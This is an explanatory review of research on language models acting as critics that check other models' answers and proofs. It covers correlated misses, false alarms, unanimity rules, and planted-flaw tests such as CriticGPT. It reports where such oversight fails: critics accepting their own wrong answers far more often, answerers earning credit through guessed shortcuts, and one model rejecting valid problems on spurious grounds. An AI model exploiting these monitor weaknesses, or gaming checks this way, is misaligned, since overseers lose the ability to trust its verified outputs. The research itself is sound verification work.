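| 5 | 1 | 99.8% | 25 | 95.3% |
| 10 | fewer than 0.01 | 99.999% | 9 | 98.2% |

After five critics, 95.3% of the accepted answers are right, while a calculation that assumes the critics are independent gives 99.8%. That calculation underestimates the share of wrong answers about twentyfold after five critics and about 3,000-fold after ten. The two calculations give the same result for the first critic, so a test of one critic can't reveal the problem.

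The first critic in this example catches 70% of the errors that reach it, the fifth 26% and the tenth 14%. Matching the reliability of five independent critics would take 37 of these. Once there are many critics, doubling their number cuts the surviving errors to about a third, which a single extra critic would do if the critics' errors were independent.

Han therefore recommends adding different kinds of critics instead of more of the same, for example a model from another family or a tool that runs the code. The formula only approximates such a mixture, because it assumes that all critics miss a given error at the same rate. Changing the model family may also help less than it seems to. Han cites a measurement in which nine judge models from seven families supplied only about as much information as two independent votes.

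### Errors that no critic catches

If there are errors that the critics never catch, adding critics has a ceiling. Call the share of such errors u. However large k becomes, mₖ can't fall below u, so the share of accepted answers that are right can't rise above

p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀)u).

If half the answers are right and every critic misses the same 10% of the errors, at most 91% of the accepted answers can be right. For the invented batch with 700 right answers, the limit is 96%, since 30 of the 300 wrong answers always get through. For the batch with 200 right answers, it is 71%. Critics that share these misses can cut the odds of error at most tenfold, whereas the invented proof check cut them sixtyfold. To match the proof check, the errors that every critic misses would have to be fewer than 1 in 60.

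Han also explains how to measure these quantities. The tester collects wrong answers from the answerer being checked and runs the critic several times on each. Errors from another source may be easier or harder to catch. Two verdicts per wrong answer are enough to estimate the correlation. In a simulation with a true correlation of 0.30, two verdicts gave an estimate of 0.274, and three or more gave almost the exact value.

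The ceiling is much harder to measure. Han simulated one critic that never caught 10% of the errors, and another that caught those same errors 3% of the time. The first has a ceiling of 91%, and the second has none. With five verdicts per error, the results looked nearly the same, because an error that a critic misses 97% of the time gets past all five checks 86% of the time. The difference became clear with 50 verdicts. This difference may not matter much in practice, since removing nine in ten of those errors would take 76 critics of the second kind.

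All of Han's tests used simulated critics, with miss rates that Han chose. In one test, Han fitted the model to eight verdicts per error and predicted that 95.4% of accepted answers would be right after five critics. The true figure was 95.3%. This shows that the method works if critics behave as the model assumes, but the tests don't show whether real critics do. Han also chose the correlation of 0.3 for illustration.

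### When another critic makes things worse

Real critics also raise false alarms, and some right answers trigger them more often than others. Han gives the example of valid code written in an unusual style. Critics therefore filter right answers too, and those that remain are the ones critics are more likely to accept. Another critic raises the share of accepted answers that are right only if it is more likely to pass the surviving right answers than the surviving wrong ones.

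That condition can fail even when the critics are decent on average. In Han's second example, half the answers are again right, and a critic passes on average 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a ratio of 2.2. By Aksu's criterion, every added critic should then help. But with the variation Han assumes, the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 69.0% after one critic to 78.7% after five, then falls to 62% after twenty.

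Adding critics starts to hurt at the sixth. The fifth critic passes 75.0% of the right answers that reach it and 74.2% of the wrong ones, so it still helps slightly. The sixth passes 76.5% of the right ones and 77.7% of the wrong ones. Of 500 right and 500 wrong answers, about 91 right and 25 wrong remain after five critics, and about 5 right and 3 wrong remain after twenty.

In this example, few right answers are so clearly right that critics nearly always pass them, while a somewhat larger share of wrong answers look right enough to pass as often. Han proves that this comparison determines the effect of adding many critics. If answers that nearly always pass are rarer among right answers than among wrong ones, adding enough critics will make the accepted answers worse, whatever the averages are.

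Letting the answerer try again seems to help less than Han suggests. Han's reasoning is that rejecting a right answer then only causes a delay, but the accepted answer still has to survive the critics, however many attempts came before it. If critics reject a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones, an accepted answer is less likely to be right than it would be without them.

### The price of never accepting an error

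Balcan and colleagues study a critic that learns, unlike Han's, and ask how many mistakes it must make while learning if it may accept few wrong steps or none. The learner starts with a set H of candidate critics. It can assume that one of them is always right, but it isn't told which. It judges a series of reasoning steps, and after each verdict an expert tells it whether the step was correct.

If both kinds of mistake count equally, the learner can follow the majority of the remaining candidates. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them. With |H| candidates, the learner therefore makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, which is three for eight candidates and 19 for a million.

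If the learner must never accept a wrong step, it can accept a step only when every remaining candidate accepts it, since any one of them might be the perfect critic. All its mistakes are then rejections of right steps, and each mistake may eliminate only one candidate. The learner can therefore make as many as |H| − 1 mistakes, or 999,999 for a million candidates.

For example, suppose an answerer keeps using the same eight steps, exactly one of which is invalid. There are eight candidate critics, and each rejects a different step and accepts the other seven. A learner that must never accept the invalid step has to reject the first step it is given, in case that is the invalid one. If the expert says the step was valid, that eliminates one candidate, and the same can happen with the next step. The learner may reject all seven valid steps before it identifies the invalid one.

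If it is allowed a single soundness mistake, it can accept every step until the expert marks one as invalid, which reveals the answer. It makes one mistake in total instead of seven. With a thousand steps, it would make one instead of 999.

Balcan and colleagues call the number of wrong steps that the learner may accept its *soundness mistake budget*. Under their general bound, for any set of a million candidates, the best learner can be forced to make as many as 999,999 mistakes with a budget of zero, but no more than 1,413 with a budget of one and no more than 181 with a budget of two.

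How much a budget helps depends on the candidates. In a river-crossing puzzle with unknown rules, the learner can keep a list of known legal moves and reject everything else. Each mistake adds a legal move to the list, so the learner never accepts an illegal one, and this does not raise its limit of log₂|H| mistakes. Another task has ten separate parts, each with 100 possible steps, one of them invalid. A learner with no budget for soundness mistakes may make 990 mistakes there, and each soundness mistake allowed reduces that total by 98. The paper also describes an infinite set of geometric candidates for which a learner with too small a budget can go on rejecting correct steps forever.

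Requiring unanimity is the same as accepting an answer only if no critic objects. But Balcan and colleagues' learner has one perfect member on its panel, and an expert's corrections gradually remove the others. A panel of language models lacks both advantages. Without corrections, an overstrict critic stays on the panel and keeps rejecting the same right answers.

A critic also has to learn from the results of its own verdicts. Balcan and colleagues consider a critic that learns only from records of a perfect critic. Such records never show how an answerer behaves after a critic rejects a good step. The paper constructs an answerer that responds to such a rejection with a bad step it would otherwise hardly ever propose. A critic trained on the records must either reject many good steps or accept bad ones far more often than a critic trained on its own interactions. Han's advice to test critics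 on the answerer's own errors has a similar basis, since a critic's error rates depend on what the answerer gives it.

### Rejecting a proof on a single objection

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions*, tried the strict rule on mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. A model checks each proof several times, and the system rejects the proof if the model reports a critical error in any check. They built three versions of the system.

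- *Simple*: the model checks the whole proof several times.
- *Vertical*: the system cuts the proof into pieces of a few lines, and the model examines each piece closely, with the whole proof at hand for context.
- *Progressive*: the model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter. A proof drops out as soon as a check finds an error, so only those that keep passing get every check.

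Majority voting, a common way to combine several runs of a model, had almost no effect on accuracy in their experiments. They suggest that often only a few checks catch the critical mistake, and the others outvote them. Suppose a check has a 30% chance of catching a particular error. In 12 checks, a majority will catch it only about 4% of the time, but at least one will catch it about 99% of the time. Aksu's analysis of voting reaches a similar conclusion. More votes help if each vote is right more than half the time, and do harm if each is right less than half the time. Adding votes therefore makes a critic more likely to catch the errors it usually catches, but also more likely to miss the ones it usually misses.

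Huang and colleagues mainly used 1,000 solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, each marked by people out of seven. They counted a solution as correct only if it had full marks. With a single check, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, rejected 8.3% of the correct solutions and, judging by its overall score, passed about 34% of the wrong ones. With the progressive method, it rejected 15.0% of the correct solutions and passed 18.4% of the wrong ones. Results on a subset of 300 solutions were similar.

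If the invented batch of 700 right and 300 wrong answers went through these checks, the progressive method would accept about 47 fewer wrong answers and about 47 fewer right ones than a single check would. The wrong share of accepted answers would fall from 14% to 8.5%. Before counting the resources the extra checks use, the progressive method is worth having if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than accepting a right one does good.

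These figures don't fit the theory of independent critics. The progressive method checks each part of a proof up to three times, within the whole, within a half and within a quarter. Three independent checks with a miss rate of 34% would miss 4% of the wrong proofs, but the measured figure is 18.4%. A correlation of about 0.5 in Han's formula would produce that figure. This estimate is rough, because checking a quarter of a proof is a different task from checking the whole, and short proofs get fewer checks.

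False alarms overlap too. Huang and colleagues also report a balanced score for each method, the harmonic mean of the share of right proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected. For GPT-5-mini, it rose from 0.78 with one check to 0.87 with 12 checks of the whole proof. If false alarms were independent, 12 checks would reject about 62% of the right proofs, and the score would drop to about 0.55. A score of 0.87 is possible only if they reject at most 23%. The checks must often have objected to the same right proofs, so the strict rule rejected far fewer of them than the upper limit of k times the false alarm rate allows.

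How many correct answers the strict rule rejects also depends on the model. Huang and colleagues found that, in a single check, strong and weak models accepted similar shares of the correct proofs and differed mainly in how many errors they caught. Weaker models tended to gain more from the strict rule, but also to reject more correct proofs under it.

The progressive method scored 0.85, almost as well as 12 full checks, for about a fifth of the price (1.4 cents per proof instead of 7.1). A later paper, *Proof Verification Is Obligation Coverage*, tests a checker that lists what a proof has to establish and examines each item. This checker did better on the first 50 solutions, but the progressive method was the strongest on 300, with 90.0% accuracy.

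Checking a proof in another form may therefore help more than rechecking it in the same form. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. In their system, a model rewrites a proof as self-contained blocks, each with its own premises and conclusion, and checks each block separately. The system repeats this up to eight times and combines the results by the strict rule. They compared it with a model that read the original proof the same number of times.

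On competition proofs, both methods found about 90% of the faulty steps, and the block method raised fewer false alarms. On 100 research papers with known errors, the block method found considerably more of the errors. This fits Han's advice to vary the critics, but short blocks may also be easier to check, which would lower the miss rate without making the checks more independent.

Huang and colleagues also used their critics to improve proofs. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote solutions to the six problems of the 2025 Olympiad and revised them in response to the errors the critic reported. People marked the final versions out of 42. The model scored 13 without a critic, 17 with 12 checks of the whole proof in each round, and 22 with the progressive method, which used nearly eight times as many tokens as working without a critic. Only one of the six final proofs in the best run earned full marks.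 Its proofs for two problems scored zero with every method, and no number of critics can help if the answerer never finds a proof to accept. With one run per method and only six problems, the difference between 17 and 22 could be due to chance.

The measured false alarm rates depend on the human marks being right, so Huang and colleagues examined some of the proofs that humans had marked correct but the strict rule had rejected. Of ten that Gemini 3 Pro rejected, eight contained a critical error that the human markers had missed. But of the 20 rejections they reviewed from Qwen3-30B, a much smaller open model, 18 were groundless.

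GPT-5-mini fell in between. An earlier version of the paper reports a review of 13 of the model's rejections, which found five critical errors, five minor ones and three groundless objections. If the same proportions held for all the model's rejections, its actual false alarm rate on the 300 solutions would be about 9%, not 14%.

The samples are small, and the reviewers were testing their own method. They also looked mainly at proofs that the markers had accepted and the critic had rejected. If both the markers and the critic missed an error, the proof would still count as correctly accepted. The review can therefore show that a critic's measured false alarm rate is too high, but not how many of these shared errors remain.

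## Experiments with answer keys: which wrong answers critics accept

To count a critic's errors, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Human markers can overlook errors, as they did in the Olympiad proofs, but using questions with known answers largely avoids this problem. Models answer the questions, critics judge the answers without seeing the key, and researchers compare the verdicts with the key to count misses and false alarms. This comparison also reveals mistakes that the answerer and the critic share.

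Most answer keys give only the final answer, so they can't expose bad reasoning that reaches the right one. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions where a model guessed or searched for the answer instead of deriving it. These made up 2.2% of solutions to ordinary problems, 28.3% at Olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. Depending on the model, 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers that earned credit came from such shortcuts. The counts come from an automatic detector, which found only 61% of the cases that experts had marked. It also flagged some solutions that the experts had passed, so its overall rate (32%) was close to theirs (35%).

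Some of these shortcuts are harmless to a person who only wants the answer. One problem was to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model estimated their size, tested the numbers around 200,162 and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. The answer is still certain to be right, because a number has only one factorisation into primes. A formula guessed from a few cases has no such guarantee, but it earns the same credit if it happens to be correct.

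If a critic rejects a correct answer because of a wrong step in the reasoning, the experiment counts a false alarm, even though the critic found a real error. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which steps a model's final answer depended on and found that most wrong steps had no effect on it. A model was more likely to reach the right answer despite a wrong step on multiple-choice science questions than in a mathematics competition, because the science questions offered only a few options.

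### Fifteen models judging one another

In 2025, Zhou and colleagues ran one of the largest experiments of this kind. They used 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks: 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 on college-level knowledge and 901 in reasoning about texts. Fourteen open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus OpenAI's GPT-4o, served as both answerers and critics. Each model answered every problem 64 times, and the share of right answers across all models measured how easy the problem was. The critics then judged eight of each model's answers to each problem, four right and four wrong where possible.

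Critics accepted more of the right answers on easier problems, but the share of wrong answers they caught showed no consistent trend. Zhou and colleagues attribute the first result to how critics tended to work. They solved the problem themselves and compared results, so a critic that got the problem wrong rejected the right answer. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags match with probability 1/3, because two of the six balls in Bob's bag have the colour that Alice moved. A small model answered 1/3, but GPT-4o, as the critic, calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's rejections of right answers contained a mistake of this sort, which leaves more than half of them unexplained.

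This habit can make a critic less accurate than a coin toss. Some of the reasoning problems have three options: yes, no and uncertain. A critic that has chosen a wrong option rejects every right answer and accepts every wrong answer that matches its own. That is half of the wrong answers if they split evenly between the two wrong options. On the hardest reasoning problems, the critics scored below chance.

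Whether critics caught errors depended most on the strength of the answerer. When Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, checked mathematics answers, it missed 32% of the wrong answers from the small model Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. If a critic misses 83% of errors, its acceptance of an answer reduces the odds that the answer is wrong by at most 17%. Zhou and colleagues compared only problems that every answerer had got wrong at least once, so the stronger models' errors were not simply on harder problems.

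They suggest that weak answerers make obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong ones make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. In their example, Paul and Jesse each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the chance that the sum is even is 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then counted that case as even and got 100%. The critic, Qwen2.5-72B, caught the contradiction and worked out the right answer. GPT-4o left out the case where both players pick 2, but made no other mistake and got 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this answer, although it had solved the problem correctly when judging Llama's.

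As a wider test of the explanation, another model searched the wrong answers for contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing conclusions. These flaws were rarer in wrong answers from stronger answerers. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since strong and weak answerers differ in other ways too. A direct test would compare errors from the same answerer that show such surface signs with errors that don't.

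Model family and mistakes in the answer key could also contribute to the pattern. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same family, so the 83% figure may partly reflect a critic's tendency to accept wrong answers from a related model. That can't explain the whole pattern, because nearly all the critics missed more errors from stronger answerers. If the answer key is wrong, a strong answerer is more likely than a weak one to give the correct answer, and a critic that rightly accepts it is counted as missing an error.

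A critic's own problem-solving ability helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where the correlation between solving problems well and judging answers well was above 0.9. On hard problems the benefit levelled off. In one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but they judged answers about equally well. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but Qwen2.5-7B was clearly the worse critic. Being able to solve a problem was therefore not enough to recognise a subtle error in someone else's solution.

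As a result, a critic helps a weak answerer more than a strong one. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Google's Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. As critics for the strongest answerers, neither GPT-4o nor the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy by more than about 10 points.

### The same questions with newer critics

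Most of these models date from 2024, and the rest from 2025. Zhou and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3-235B, and with two models that reason at length before giving a verdict. Errors from strong answerers were again harder to catch. The only difference was that the two reasoning models caught more errors on easier problems.

The nearest thing to a replication on 2026 models uses proofs instead of final answers. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had mathematicians mark 888 model-written proofs for university-level problems. The mathematicians checked every step and separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. Eleven models then judged the proofs. Kong and colleagues scored each verdict first on whether it was right, and then on whether the critic had also given the right reasons.

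| Critic | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Wrong proofs not rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 21% | 27% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22% | 29% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 35% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 62% | 65% |

These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which an earlier model had given conflicting verdicts in repeated checks. This selection favours plausible proofs with hidden errors. However, verdicts alone overstate how well the critics find errors. The last column shows that when GPT-5.5 rejected a wrong proof, it failed to identify the actual error about a quarter of the time.

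The comparison partly supports the finding that better solvers make better critics. On 91 proofs of doctoral-level problems, models that were better at writing proofs tended to reject more of the wrong ones (a rank correlation of 0.78). But they also tended to accept fewer of the right ones (−0.49), so their overall scores as critics were hardly better (0.21). GPT-5.5, the best at writing proofs, was simply strict, and 94 of its 95 false alarms came from treating a conventional omission or a choice of notation as a real error.

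The effect of difficulty also carries over only partly. GPT-5.5 accepted 79% of the correct proofs overall but only 53% in the doctoral-level group, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted more than 90% in both. Zhou and colleagues' explanation depends on the critic rejecting whatever it can't reproduce, which a lenient critic may not do.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) also found that small critics' main weakness is missing errors. On average, the share of errors missed was 13.3 percentage points higher for small open models than for frontier models, while their false alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. Yet across 12 runs with different instructions, one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, found 137 of 140 errors at least once. With the strictest single instruction, it found 108. The model could therefore detect most of the errors, though 137 is probably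 optimistic because instructions found by searching tend to suit the errors they were tested on.

### A critic's own mistakes

The critic is often the same model that wrote the answer. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems, step by step. Each model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. This result, which the paper presents as a reason for optimism, shows only that each model did better than it would have by accepting every step, because accepting every step would make the two shares equal.

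*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are lenient towards their own errors. The study used six small open models that can read images and five sets of questions about medical images, such as scans and microscope slides. When the models checked their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and question set, the rate of accepting wrong answers was higher than the rate of rejecting right ones.

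A high miss rate could mean only that a critic accepts almost anything. To find out, Jin and colleagues collected wrong answers from all six models and had every model judge all of them, without naming the source. This gives a six-by-six grid, with the models' verdicts on their own errors along the diagonal. They then fitted a statistical model that, in outline, splits the chance of acceptance into three parts:

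log-odds of accepting a wrong answer = critic's general leniency + how easily this answerer's errors pass + extra leniency if critic and answerer are the same model.

The first term covers a critic's general tendency to accept wrong answers, for example if it accepts 80% of them whatever their source. The second term covers cases where one answerer's wrong answers easily fool every critic. The third term is positive only if a critic accepts its own wrong answers more often than the first two terms predict.

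All six critics were more likely to accept a wrong answer when it was their own. The odds of acceptance were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high as for comparable errors from other models. For example, a critic that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept 78% of its own at the lower ratio and 93% at the higher.

A critic may favour its own answer or just make the same mistake again. The odds ratios can't separate these explanations, because a model's own errors fall on questions it finds hard, while other models' errors include questions it could have answered correctly. Another of Jin and colleagues' experiments suggests that repeated mistakes are a large part of the explanation. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time, so hiding the answer from the critic doesn't make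 the critic independent.

Looking at the image did not ensure a proper check either. Jin and colleagues swapped each image for a similar one from the same question set. Of the answers they had accepted before, the critics still accepted 66.4% of the wrong ones and 70.4% of the right ones. The swap therefore made them stop accepting right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate.

A narrower check worked better. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. If the two answers differ, it writes a neutral question about the visible feature that would tell them apart. A fresh run answers this question from the image, without knowing either answer, and its observation decides whether the first answer stands. This is close to requiring evidence for the answer. In a trial, the check overturned 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the right ones. It can't catch a mistake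 that the model repeats, because the two answers then agree.

The effect may be smaller in other fields. For five models that Jin and colleagues compared, miss rates were 22 to 34 percentage points higher for medical images than for general ones. For text, *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether four models resisted corrections to their own drafts when a program had confirmed that the corrections were right, and found little or no sign that authorship mattered. The critic had much less to decide in that experiment, because the program had already determined which version was correct.

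### Choosing a critic from another family

If critics are lenient towards their own errors, one remedy is to use a critic from another developer. Lu and colleagues found that this helps when they had models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families check one another's answers on nine benchmarks. For the strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, accuracy improved most when models checked answers from another family, less when they checked answers from another model in their own family, and hardly at all when they checked their own.

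Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers and those of models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Lu and colleagues then measured how similar the critic's own solutions were to those of the model it was checking. The more similar the solutions were, the more wrong answers the critic accepted, even when the two models came from different families.

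Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, reached a less encouraging result. They had 15 open models from five families judge fixed claims as true or false, and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. To compare pairs within and across families, they used *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written reply. With one kind of probe, the correlation between two models' errors fell from 0.36 within a family to 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

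The correlation matters less than one might expect because two critics can accept the same false claim by coincidence. If both have a miss rate p and their errors have a correlation ρ, the share of errors that both miss is

p² + ρ × p(1 − p).

If two critics each miss 30% of wrong answers, lowering the correlation between their misses from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both miss from 16.6% to 14.5%. Replacing one of them with a critic that misses 20%, at the original correlation, reduces it to 12.6%. So replacing a critic with a more accurate one from the same family can help more than replacing it with an equally weak one from another family. Individual pairs in Gorbett and colleagues' experiment ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so family is a poor guide to how a particular pair will perform.

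These results differ from Lu and colleagues' partly because the tasks differ. Lu and colleagues' critics judged answers that other models had written, which contain the answerer's typical mistakes. A critic from a different model family is less likely to repeat those mistakes. No model in Gorbett and colleagues' experiment had written the claims. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that the shared errors were mostly about claims that are hard for all models, such as popular misconceptions, and using a critic from a different family does not help with those. They also note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output.

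Lu and colleagues' comparison may also overstate the benefit of changing families. Their Qwen3 and DeepSeek models were the strongest answerers, so when these models checked another family's answers, they were often checking a weaker model. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that a weaker model's errors would be easier to catch, whatever the critic's family. Weaker models also have more room to improve. A fairer test would compare critics of equal strength on the same wrong answers.

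In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions without knowing who had written them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than models from other families did, and it favoured answers from its own family by about as much. This suggests that switching to a critic from another family would reduce the bias more than switching to another model in the same family. Revealing the names slightly reduced the bias, so the favouritism was probably not deliberate.

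However, Kim and colleagues found that when checking citations, critics tended to agree if they were equally strict or lenient. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, DeepSeek's R1 model scored 0.53 with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and 0.50 with another DeepSeek model. Invented references written by GPT-5.1 were the hardest kind to catch for all three models in one comparison, including GPT-5.1 itself, so a model's leniency towards itself doesn't fully explain the difficulty.

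A user therefore can't rely on the name of the model family and has to measure how many of the answerer's own errors a critic misses, as Han also recommends.

### Finding shared errors without a key

Measuring shared errors normally requires an answer key, which users of critics rarely have. Gorbett and colleagues devised a test that works without one. It pairs each claim with its *complement*, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, the claim that 61 is less than 72 is paired with the claim that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both has made an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error.

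Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both also accept the true claim, so the test exposes those 6. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim. If both reject it, they agree on a consistent but wrong answer, which looks the same as agreement on the truth. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no test using only the unlabelled verdicts can rule out such errors.

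When applied to the models' written verdicts, the test exposed 71% to 98% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. These figures are inflated because the models answered "yes" too readily and so accepted both claims in many pairs. Correcting for this bias lowers the range to 30% to 78%. For probes trained to answer both claims of a pair, the test exposed as little as 5%. It exposes the fewest errors in consistent critics, which people would most like to use, because they rarely contradict themselves.

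The test can miss much of the shared error. On three of the datasets, which covered questions about texts, logical inference and film reviews, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, after the same correction. The test established only a minimum of 2% to 11%, and it gives no useful maximum. It also requires true complements, which are easy to write for a comparison of two numbers but much harder for a long proof or program.

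### GPT-4 as its own critic

Self-critique initially seemed promising because checking an answer was thought to be easier than finding one. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) tested this idea with a 2023 version of GPT-4 on tasks that a simple program can check exactly. In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours a network so that no two connected points share a colour. In Blocksworld, it plans how to stack blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the words disguised.

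GPT-4 proposed an answer, then judged it in a separate query. If it rejected the answer, it tried again after seeing the criticism, up to 15 times. In another version, an exact checker judged the answer, and GPT-4 was told only whether it was wrong. The first three columns of figures show the share of 100 problems solved.

| Task | Single answer | GPT-4 as critic | Exact checker | GPT-4's miss rate | GPT-4's false alarm rate |
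|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

Solutions to graph colouring, a problem like colouring a map, are easy to check. Yet GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, often because it cited connections that didn't exist. Of the 30 colourings it accepted, 25 (83%) were wrong, compared with 76% of all those it judged.

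Most of the improvement with the exact checker came from repeated attempts. When GPT-4 answered the same question up to 25 times without feedback, and the checker picked out any correct answer, it solved 42% of the Game of 24 problems and 44% of the colouring problems. Detailed criticism made little difference, except in Blocksworld, where pointing out the first error raised the success rate from 60% to 87%.

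GPT-4's worst failures as a critic were false alarms, while most of the newer critics of proofs and medical images erred mainly by accepting too much. The tasks differ, so progress in the models may not be the only reason for this change. Some newer models also check their work while answering. Lu and colleagues searched answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They suggest this is why a separate round of self-checking adds so little for the newer models.

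Lu and colleagues' experiments also showed the expected advantage of checking over solving. Critics improved accuracy most on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics. They helped less with factual questions, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

Models can now also write the exact checker themselves, but not reliably, since they may choose the wrong test for the program to apply. Even the best of the 19 models in *VerifierBench*, GPT-6 Astra, was far from perfect at writing such programs. On average, the models' programs accepted 79.2% of valid solutions when the task was to make the right calls to a software tool, but only 27.7% when the program had to inspect the state in which an agent had left a system.

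## Experiments with planted flaws, and flaws noticed but not reported

An answer key can show that a critic was right to reject an answer, but not whether the critic found the mistake. Kong and colleagues could check this only because mathematicians had marked every proof step by step. An easier method is to plant a mistake in a correct solution. The researcher changes one step, records which one, and checks whether the critic identifies it. The original solution serves as a control, because any objection to it is a false alarm.

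Experiments with planted flaws can reveal when a model rejects a flawed problem without having found the flaw. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each made up of a valid problem and a copy in which one changed detail made the situation physically impossible. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of the impossible problems but also 14 of the valid ones, and every time it cited only the difficulty of doing the calculation by hand. The other 13 models together rejected impossible problems 279 times and named the planted flaw in 275 of those replies.

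The method's weakness is that planted flaws may differ from natural ones. A natural error often follows from a misunderstanding that affects the whole solution, whereas a planted one tends to be inconsistent with the surrounding text. A critic that resembles the answerer may share its misunderstanding, but there is no particular reason for it to share a mistake someone else inserted. Tests with planted flaws therefore provide little evidence about errors that the critic and answerer share.

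### Bugs inserted into ChatGPT's code

The best-known early experiment with planted flaws produced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to comment on code written by ChatGPT. Paid contractors edited subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and wrote a review comment exposing each one (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). One edit changed a function that made n separate empty lists into one that made n references to the same list, so changing one list changed them all. OpenAI asked the contractors to keep only bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts.

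The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered program without knowing who had written them. They judged whether each critique mentioned the inserted bug, missed a severe problem, raised trivial complaints or invented a problem. They agreed far more about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about its other qualities. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automatic tests, and McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because the ratings were less consistent.

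The second test set contained natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a person had noticed during ordinary rating work. These were less severe than the inserted bugs and easier for people to catch, partly because OpenAI collected only bugs that somebody had already caught. Neither set represents the natural bugs that nobody notices.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. The paper's charts show catch rates of roughly 70% to 80% for the model critics. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but only 63% on natural ones. Part of that drop may be because human reviewers do better on natural bugs.

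Another part probably comes from the training, which used mostly inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Before they added a search procedure, its critiques of natural bugs could be less complete than ordinary ChatGPT's.

Invented bugs were the main cost. The more problems a critique lists, the more likely it is to include the real bug, and also a false one. CriticGPT invented fewer problems than ChatGPT but many more than people did. The search procedure let OpenAI choose a balance between missed and invented bugs:

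1. It forces the model to begin by quoting a passage of the program, which commits the model to criticising something there.
2. It generates four continuations and keeps the two that a separate scoring model rates highest.
3. It makes the model quote a further passage, and repeats the process for four rounds in all.
4. From the resulting 28 critiques, it picks the one with the highest value of score + bonus × number of passages criticised.

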